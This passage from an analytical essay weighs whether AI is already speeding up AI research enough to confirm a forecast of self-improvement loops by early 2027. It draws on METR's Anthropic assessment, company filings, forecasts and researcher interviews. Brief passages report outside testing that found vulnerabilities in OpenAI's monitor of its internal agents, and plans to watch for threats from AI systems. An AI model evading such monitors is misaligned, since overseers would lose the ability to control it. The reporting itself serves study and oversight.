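METR's result of 1.9 was higher than earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. Mowshowitz (2026) collected two of these estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

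| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's calculation with every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

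The 1.4 is the hardest figure in the table to interpret. METR offered two explanations for why the speed-up shrinks when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the 1.4 may understate its progress. It matters which explanation is right, because an extra 40% a year is a useful gain, while an extra 90% is close to transformative.

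Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would make one year look fast but give no reason to expect the same of the next. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased internal models rule that explanation out. They do make it less likely, but a year contains only a limited number of models, and the wide range in METR's alternative analyses shows how much the result depends on how the models are compared.

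METR also restricted its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", where a program or a person can easily check the answer. News coverage tended to omit that condition. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". But Epoch AI's trials found that models that do very well on benchmarks still fall short on ordinary research work, so progress on that work may have been slower. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because the best models already get most of the answers right.

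### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that the redactions had affected them. It listed what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

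Readers can therefore check the calculation behind the 1.9 more fully than METR's reasons for believing it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment for anyone using the growth model, because it bears on whether a shortage of experiments will stop the loop. It is also one of the hardest to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

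Mowshowitz infers from METR's wording that the hidden evidence may be stronger than the public evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion.

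METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight. Its staff saw far more than any other outsiders have described seeing, and according to Mowshowitz they had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also acknowledged that it has an incentive not to criticise, because it could lose future access to companies if it complains about redactions.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can speed up because it hires better people or buys more chips, so METR also had to estimate how much AI had contributed. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, an 80% share means it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

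METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Experiments use compute as well, however, and Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI some of the credit that belongs to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have wanted to give them proportionally more chips for testing their ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

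$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the compute for research. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain when measured in logarithms. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves about 44% for AI's labour and 36% for the additional chips. This rough calculation agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half, which he says does not depend on this particular equation.

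Tadepalli's argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and only the company knows how its research compute actually grew. The phrase "due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what happens next, because a loop that needs new chips at every turn is limited by how fast the company can buy them, while one that runs mostly on better ideas can continue on the chips it has.

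### What a doubling requires of researchers

AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Effective compute grows through more chips and through better software. If growth in training compute has not sped up, software has to supply all of the acceleration. Write $f$ for the share of the old growth that came from software and $k$ for how many times faster software must now improve. Doubling the total requires

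$$(1-f) + fk = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 1 + \frac{1}{f}$$

If software supplied half of the old growth, it must now be improving three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes they matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour if the compute for experiments stays the same. Making software improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that the gain needed by autumn 2026 is about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

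A tenfold gain in this sense is larger than the gain from giving each researcher nine assistants, because the assistants would get in each other's way. It is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra notes is a close match.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own speed and the tenfold figure is deduced from METR's estimate. That figure also depends heavily on the assumption that compute for experiments did not rise faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that compute rose in step with labour, the square root no longer applies, and labour would need to increase only two- or threefold, plus something for the harder ideas, to produce the same acceleration.

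METR's observations are more consistent with a large gain in assistance than with replacement. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. This evidence supports the measured acceleration reading of Ba's forecast and counts against the idea that autonomous succession had arrived by October.

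### A threshold that Anthropic met by expecting to

The question mattered in practice because Anthropic has a formal test for this kind of acceleration. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in either of two ways. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains both.

Anthropic would reach the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company wrote in November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that. Anthropic can also reach the threshold if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, which means two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. The baseline is the fastest extended progress Anthropic achieved before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly account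 for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

Anthropic's position changed quickly in the autumn, across successive versions of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the original, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment, on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold.

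Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

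Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores reveal faster progress only months after the research behind it. A company that waits for the scores may decide on new safeguards too late. But a company that meets a threshold because of what it expects has made a forecast, much like Ba's, and this should not count as an observation that his came true. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts, but they were redacted.

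Anthropic may have been near or past the threshold months earlier. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

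METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a value of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who had only the public material, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

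The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to the number. It has no scientific importance, since the uncertainty runs from about 1.3 to 3. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats, including threats from AI systems. These records may eventually help with scoring Ba's forecast. If a loop with little human involvement ran before February 2027, they would be the best evidence of it, provided the company let an outsider see them.

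In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, so investors may welcome signs that it is working. A share offering also gives a company legal reasons to warn about every risk it can think of. The filing alone would therefore be weak evidence of acceleration. METR's assessment is much better evidence. It came from a group with nothing to sell and appeared five days before the final amendment.

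### Google DeepMind: steady progress, then a major factor

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and to investment in the organisation.

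Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which leaves about 12% that AI handled alone. Like the share of code, this figure doesn't measure speed. A person might steer a change with one sentence and save a week, or spend a day correcting an AI's mistakes. The 12% might also be mostly routine updates. The figure is evidence of how much people are still involved, and it makes autonomous succession at Google look distant.

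Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the company's report a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

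The two accounts can both be true if AI has kept progress from slowing but hasn't sped it up. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find, so the same researchers achieve less each year. Suppose the pace at Google DeepMind would have dropped to 60% of its old level without AI, but AI kept it at 100%. AI would then be responsible for two fifths of the progress, which makes it a major factor, and the index would still climb at its old rate.

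The October report and the News International headline may also be about different things, since the report dealt with the trend in capability and the headline with how often Gemini models appear. A company can release models more often without capability rising any faster, if each model improves less on the last. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may have come too late for the data behind the October report.

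None of these explanations makes the interview evidence of acceleration. In it, Kavukcuoglu offered a judgement about causes. Google DeepMind measured its own pace in October, but it presented an index and a count, and a company eager to impress investors had little to gain from reporting no speed-up. Until the company publishes a steeper trend, the October result is the better guide.

The share of code that AI writes seems to be a poor measure of how much it speeds up development. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace, while Google DeepMind found no significant change. The gap might be real, perhaps because Anthropic has built its research around AI agents more thoroughly. It might also come from the measurements, since the two companies used different indexes and METR's figure for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when the calculation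 included other developers' models.

### OpenAI and its research intern

OpenAI has mainly described its automation of research as a goal. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that it might completely fail to meet this goal. March 2028 is more than a year after the deadline for Ba's forecast, so OpenAI's plan did not include autonomous succession by February 2027.

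In September 2026, the target month for its first goal, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on its progress. The intern it describes still counts as assisted development, because people set its tasks and direct its work.

Outsiders can learn little about speed from the account. If an AI takes three hours to do a task that would take a person three days, it saves most of three days only if somebody would otherwise have done the task and checking the result is quick. OpenAI did not have an outside group estimate its pace of research the way METR did at Anthropic.

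Bot Mutiny reported that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. The tests did not measure whether AI had sped up development, but they do confirm that OpenAI was using agents internally widely enough to need a monitoring system. A partial closed loop would probably run on agents like these.

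### Five thousand loops at Discovery Loop

In December 2026, the company Discovery Loop reported a count of more than 5,000 loops. Taken literally, Ba's prediction that loops would go live would be confirmed by that count.

A count of loops means almost nothing unless "loop" is defined. If a loop is one cycle of proposing a change, testing it and keeping or discarding it, Karpathy's AutoResearch, which completes twelve an hour, would pass 5,000 in about seventeen days on one chip. If a loop is a separate research project that runs for many cycles, 5,000 of them is a large operation. The count also leaves out how many loops found an improvement, whether the improvements survived a second test, and how often a person had to step in.

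Most importantly for recursion, the count does not show whether any result was used to improve the system that makes the proposals. Five thousand loops that each improved a different customer's software would leave the AI behind them no more capable than before, so they would be weaker evidence for Ba's forecast than a single loop whose result helped train the next model.

### The company Ba left

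If Ba was thinking of xAI when he wrote his post, there is little public evidence of the loop he expected. The most likely place to find it is Macrohard, the project to build a software company run by AI agents. Agents that could do everything a software company does could also do much of the engineering in AI research. But Macrohard is meant to make software products, and it could do that without helping to train Grok.

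Musk's company also bought Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI. The purchase could help start a self-improvement loop, because the program's owner can learn which AI suggestions programmers keep or reject and train a better coding model on that record. The purchase is equally consistent with a company buying an ability it had failed to build, which is plausible because Musk was reportedly dissatisfied with xAI's coding division in March.

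In August 2026, Musk reportedly admitted that the company had "fallen behind". This is modest evidence against a strong self-improvement loop at the company by that summer. A loop that had been speeding up its research since the spring should have begun to close the gap, and Musk, who seldom undersells his companies, had every reason to mention it. The company could still have had a working loop while behind its rivals, particularly if the loop was new. The admission doesn't show whether Ba was right in general, since he never wrote that the loops would be at xAI.

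### "100x productivity" against the data

Ba's other prediction, of "100x productivity", is easier to compare with numbers. The best example in its favour is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The finished code exists, but Anthropic owns Bun, so this is a company's account of its own product.

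That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Whether this is a hundredfold gain depends on how fast a person would have done the same work. A programmer who could translate and test 500 lines a day would need 1,070 working days, or 97 times as long. The gain would be 24-fold at 2,000 lines a day and nearly 490-fold at 100 lines a day. A hundredfold gain on this project is therefore believable.

But translating a program suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do and tests can show within minutes whether it does. It doesn't require deciding what to build, the part of research that models still do worst. The engineer's 11 days also cover only one project, chosen because it was suitable, rather than a year of work.

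For AI research as a whole, the highest figures from Anthropic are about a tenth of Ba's. Its staff put their gain at about twelvefold, and Cotra's calculation gave roughly tenfold. Even if researchers there became a hundred times as productive, Cotra's assumptions imply that software would at first improve only ten times as fast, because they would still run the same number of experiments. Training compute would still grow at its old rate, so overall progress would be 5.5 to 7 times as fast, then slow as ideas got harder to find.

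Nothing comparable is visible in the wider economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take about 220 years.

This comparison counts against Ba less than it appears to, because a huge change in a small part of the economy can barely move the average. If 1% of all working hours became a hundred times as productive and everyone produced the same amount as before, those hours would shrink almost to nothing, and output per hour would rise by only about 1%. AI researchers work far less than 1% of the country's hours, so they could all have reached "100x" without noticeably changing the national figures.

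## Testimony and forecasts: what other insiders and panels expect

Ba gave no evidence for his forecast, so its value depends on what he could have known and whether better-documented forecasts agree with it.

### How much Ba's word is worth

The best reason to listen to Ba is that he led research at a company that trains frontier models. People in such jobs see results months before the public does. Researchers at frontier labs often use new models in their own work before release, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues' account of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Ba probably knew how well xAI's unreleased models did when engineers asked them to improve training code, which an outsider in February 2026 couldn't know.

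Ba knew only one lab from the inside, and it was behind its rivals. The week before Ba left, Wayt reported that Musk was dissatisfied with xAI's progress. A month later, xAI's "biggest AI bet" had stalled, according to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). It isn't obvious how xAI's lag should affect the weight given to Ba's forecast. If he was extrapolating from xAI's own systems, and even those looked a year away from running self-improvement loops, the leading labs were presumably closer. If he was repeating what people across the field already believed, his job at xAI added little evidence.

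Ba had lost duties before he left, so he may have known less about day-to-day work, particularly on training data, but this only slightly weakens his testimony.

His financial interest matters more. A cofounder normally owns shares, and SpaceX was reportedly about to go public. Nolan wrote that further departures could "spook potential investors", so a cheerful farewell benefited all shareholders. Outsiders don't know how many shares Ba kept. He may have believed what he wrote, but someone in his position might well have written the same sentence even if self-improvement loops were not close.

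Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why that matters:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{Ba writes it} \mid \text{loops are coming})}{P(\text{Ba writes it} \mid \text{loops are not coming})}$$

Suppose a reader gave the loops a 30% chance before seeing the post, and that Ba had a 60% chance of writing it if the loops were coming. If founders are so optimistic that he had a 50% chance of writing it even if the loops weren't coming, the reader should move only to 34%. If that chance was only 20%, the reader should move to 56%. These numbers are made up, but Ba's stake and the lack of supporting detail both suggest the smaller update.

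The resignation is even weaker evidence about timing. Whether researchers expect AI to improve itself within a year or only in decades, they might stay at a lab to take part, or leave to start a company, work on policy or spend more time with family. Ba's cofounder Greg Yang stepped down because of illness but stayed on as an informal adviser, as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). The three cofounders who started Epochal continued building AI outside xAI.

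### Twenty-five interviews

Severin Field's interviews with AI researchers in August and September 2025, about half a year before Ba's post, are a better guide to what insiders believe. Field, Douglas and Krueger published the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The study counted xAI as a frontier lab, but the paper does not list it among the employers.

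Field and his coauthors found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two large AI conferences. The other ten came from professional contacts and participants' recommendations, which could include people who disagreed with the participants recommending them. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

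Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

The result of 20 out of 25 doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers hold this view, because only one in seven of those invited took part, and someone who has written about recursive self-improvement is more likely than most to take it seriously. Field and colleagues say they are not claiming a consensus. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and an AI model classified the transcripts for some of the charts, so any of the counts could be off by a few.

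It also isn't a forecast, since people can consider an event very dangerous without expecting it within twelve months. Field later reported that 16 of the 25 interviewees expressed doubts at some point about the "recursive" part, the idea that the gains would build on themselves. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether. Many participants therefore held something like Lambert's position, that AI does help to build AI but friction keeps the process from running away. They could agree with the weaker readings of Ba's forecast without expecting an intelligence explosion.

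### Whether outsiders would see it

According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. In the more detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, and only ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. Adding those six to the ten gives only 16, so the 17 must come from a broader question or a looser reading of the transcripts, and ten out of 20 is the safer figure to use.

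Participants who expected secrecy mostly cited competition, since selling a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up one's rivals. Ten mentioned the scarcity of chips, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do research. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, selling access to the model for less would be a poor deal.

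A startup founder in the study thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, arguing that the labs have to raise perhaps $20 billion every year and need revenue growth to show investors. Other participants expected leaks or noted that companies like to boast. Companies can also keep a model to themselves and still earn revenue by selling a smaller one trained to imitate it.

Secrecy would therefore probably delay news of a self-improvement loop rather than prevent it, because staff change jobs and investors want good news.

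### Labs against universities

The clearest division in the study was between lab and university researchers. Most frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles. Across all groups, 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field.

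Participants offered three explanations: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join a lab, those who join see it improve firsthand, and investors reward labs for big promises while reviewers reward academics for criticism.

Outsiders should defer to lab researchers, and to Ba, if the researchers are more confident because they have seen more. But if labs attract believers and then pay them to be optimistic, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. One former lab researcher argued for the first explanation by recalling how many past arguments against rapid progress had "just turned out to be false".

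Academics face pressures too, though. One doctoral student said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher said academics feared for their funding. Ba had worked in both academia and industry. He gave up teaching to help found a lab, so he had seen the technology up close, but he was also the kind of person who chooses to join a lab.

The evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace suggests the lab researchers were right to expect a speed-up. But *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test of new training methods largely support the academics' most specific objection, that language models could not produce or recognise a really new idea.

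### Milestones the researchers named in advance

Field also asked participants what events would change their minds. Their answers are valuable because they predate the events of 2026, and several can now be compared with what happened.

| Milestone named in 2025 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Claude translated about 535,000 lines of an existing program, Bun, with one engineer supervising |
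| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | OpenAI described a research intern that can do some tasks of "a few days", but not how often it succeeds |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost alone | AutoResearch runs this kind of loop by itself on far smaller models |
| AI invents a new post-training method that works on a large model | Epoch AI's two test models failed to match a recent human method |
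| AI gets better at judging research ideas, including in new fields | Claude Fable 5 still agreed with experienced safety researchers less often than another person would |

Much as in the experiments, AI has passed or nearly passed the milestones that involve carrying out a well-defined job, but has not clearly passed those that involve having or judging ideas. Fifteen participants had drawn this distinction themselves, often expecting ideas to be the harder part.

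In his August 2026 update, Field listed milestones that he said AI had passed since the interviews: top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Karpathy's AutoResearch, and Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", which has produced papers that passed peer review at workshops. The olympiad example is doubtful because one interviewee was already citing AI's results there in 2025. Workshops accept less finished work than main conferences do. AutoResearch is the best example of the three because it is an actual loop and appeared after the interviews.

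An AI reaches the 40-hour milestone when, by METR's measure, it can complete half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. In 2025, one lab researcher estimated that AI was about five doublings away and assumed a doubling every four months. At that rate, AI would reach the milestone in about 20 months, around spring 2027, slightly after Ba's deadline. At the longer-run average of six months per doubling, it would take until early 2028. OpenAI's description of its intern suggests that AI may have reached the milestone sooner, but a model that can do some tasks lasting a few days may not succeed at half of them.

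### Why the two sides can look at the same evidence

The CSET workshop, held in July 2025, a month before Field's interviews began, brought together people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Participants agreed that the labs were already using AI to speed up AI research. One lab employee described using it to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible, but disagreed about how likely it was.

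Those with strong views fell roughly into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. The participants kept talking past each other, so Toner and colleagues set out the different pictures they seemed to have in mind:

- In the explosive picture, AI takes over more and more of the research. The productivity gain starts at perhaps 20%, then grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
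- Research may become just as automated but fizzle, because each round of work no longer yields enough improvement to drive the next.
- Under Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't do hold back the whole.
- In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep discovering new kinds of work that research needs and AI can't yet do, so they stay central even if progress is very fast.

Ba's "100x productivity" is a stage in the first picture. The last picture is the least familiar, and I think it is underrated. Programmers still had work after software began translating their instructions into machine code. They wrote more ambitious programs, and much of what they do now would have made no sense to anyone in 1950. If AI research goes the same way, a lab could automate every task its staff did in 2025 and still need them.

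The workshop's most awkward finding was that new data might not settle the argument, because each side can explain away unfavorable evidence and expect it to shift back soon. People who expect fast progress can attribute any weakness in AI to a temporary fault in its tools, while those who expect slow progress can reply to any success that AI has merely automated the easy tasks and will stall on the next ones.

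This describes the reaction to the 2026 results quite well. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which the slow-progress group would expect AI to be good at. Epoch AI found that no model did Epoch's ordinary work to an employee's standard, but the fast-progress group expects better tools and newer models to fix that kind of weakness. Still, I think Toner and colleagues are a little too pessimistic. Both sides could say beforehand how long a weakness must last, or how many "easy" tasks AI must take over, before they would change their minds.

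Toner and colleagues also listed indicators to watch. They sorted these into general abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs from inside companies, and they marked three as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect:

1. the length of the tasks that AI can complete;
2. direct measurements of the pace of AI research;
3. researchers' own impressions.

METR's work at Anthropic covered the second and third. Ba's post arguably belongs to the third, but it gave no details, such as which parts of the work still need a person, and an impression is useful mainly when it includes them.

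One of the harder indicators is how a company divides its compute between experiments that people design and experiments that AI designs. This split would be unusually informative about Ba's forecast, because a company that gives most of its research compute to AI-designed experiments shows that it trusts the self-improvement loop. The workshop report also sorted benchmarks into four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. In January 2026 the organisers knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. *TasteVal* and *IdeaTaste* now partly cover the third, but the fourth still has almost none.

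### Other people's dates

OpenAI has the only forecast here that has come due. Altman had called the company's dates for both the research intern and the automated researcher "plausible", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In early September the company announced that it had reached the first goal, which Chen reported in an Engadget story of the same title (2026). Altman repeated the claim on stage later that month, according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026). OpenAI set and defined the goal and judged the result itself, so the success is weaker evidence of good forecasting than if an outsider had judged it.

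Jack Clark forecasts a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*. That date is nearly two years after Ba's deadline.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts date from 10 November 2026.

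Two other forecasts concern broader abilities. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median dates for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century.

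| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba | Recursive self-improvement loops "go live" | "Likely" by February 2027 |
| OpenAI | Research intern that does well-defined tasks under direction | September 2026 (announced as met) |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI able to create its successor with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Likely during 2027 |
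| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Apart from the intern, Ba's forecast has the earliest date in the table, but it may also describe the easiest event to achieve. A partial closed loop could run in January 2027 without contradicting any other row. If he meant autonomous succession, his date was much earlier than those of OpenAI and Clark, who had at least as good a view of the frontier and as much reason to sound optimistic.

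Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the different milestones. AI could take over AI research long before it could replace every kind of lawyer, accountant and manager. Some CSET participants thought it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would be good at nearly everything, while others expected each new field to require a lot of data, or slow trial and error in the real world.

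But different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Outdoing top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder than beating nine tenths of professionals at non-physical jobs. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder event roughly even odds within 14 months, while the median expert on the institute's panel expected the easier one in 24 years. The panel answered before METR published its assessment, and some members would probably give earlier dates now. But they would have to change their minds enormously to close the gap, so at least one of these groups is badly wrong about how fast AI is advancing.

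### One measurement behind many forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. On 12 February, two days after Ba's post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Even the forecasters best known for expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 therefore thought their own scenario was too fast when Ba gave his twelve-month forecast.

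In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group's dates "haven't changed much". METR's assessment came out after that update, and the group rewrote its forecast within a week.

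Lifland and colleagues started from METR's judgement that AI had caused about 80% of Anthropic's doubling in pace. Measured in logarithms, that gives $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to extend the trend:

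| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold effect in November | Median of February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

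The first result falls in the month of Ba's deadline and concerns something close to autonomous succession. No other published forecast supports a demanding reading of his words as strongly. But the group got a later date when it also required the model to match a smaller, 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, and overall it forecasts only that the milestone will probably arrive sometime in 2027.

The close agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment influenced the final forecast most. Tadepalli's argument implies a share of about 44%, which would reduce AI's effect to $2^{0.44}$, or about 1.4-fold, and push several of the dates back. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that these would overturn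 the main conclusions.

A forecast that moves by a year or more after one report may move back after the next. But all three of the group's updates during 2026 moved towards earlier dates. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, so this run suggests they had been reacting too slowly, though three updates are too few to be sure.

### What investors and founders reveal

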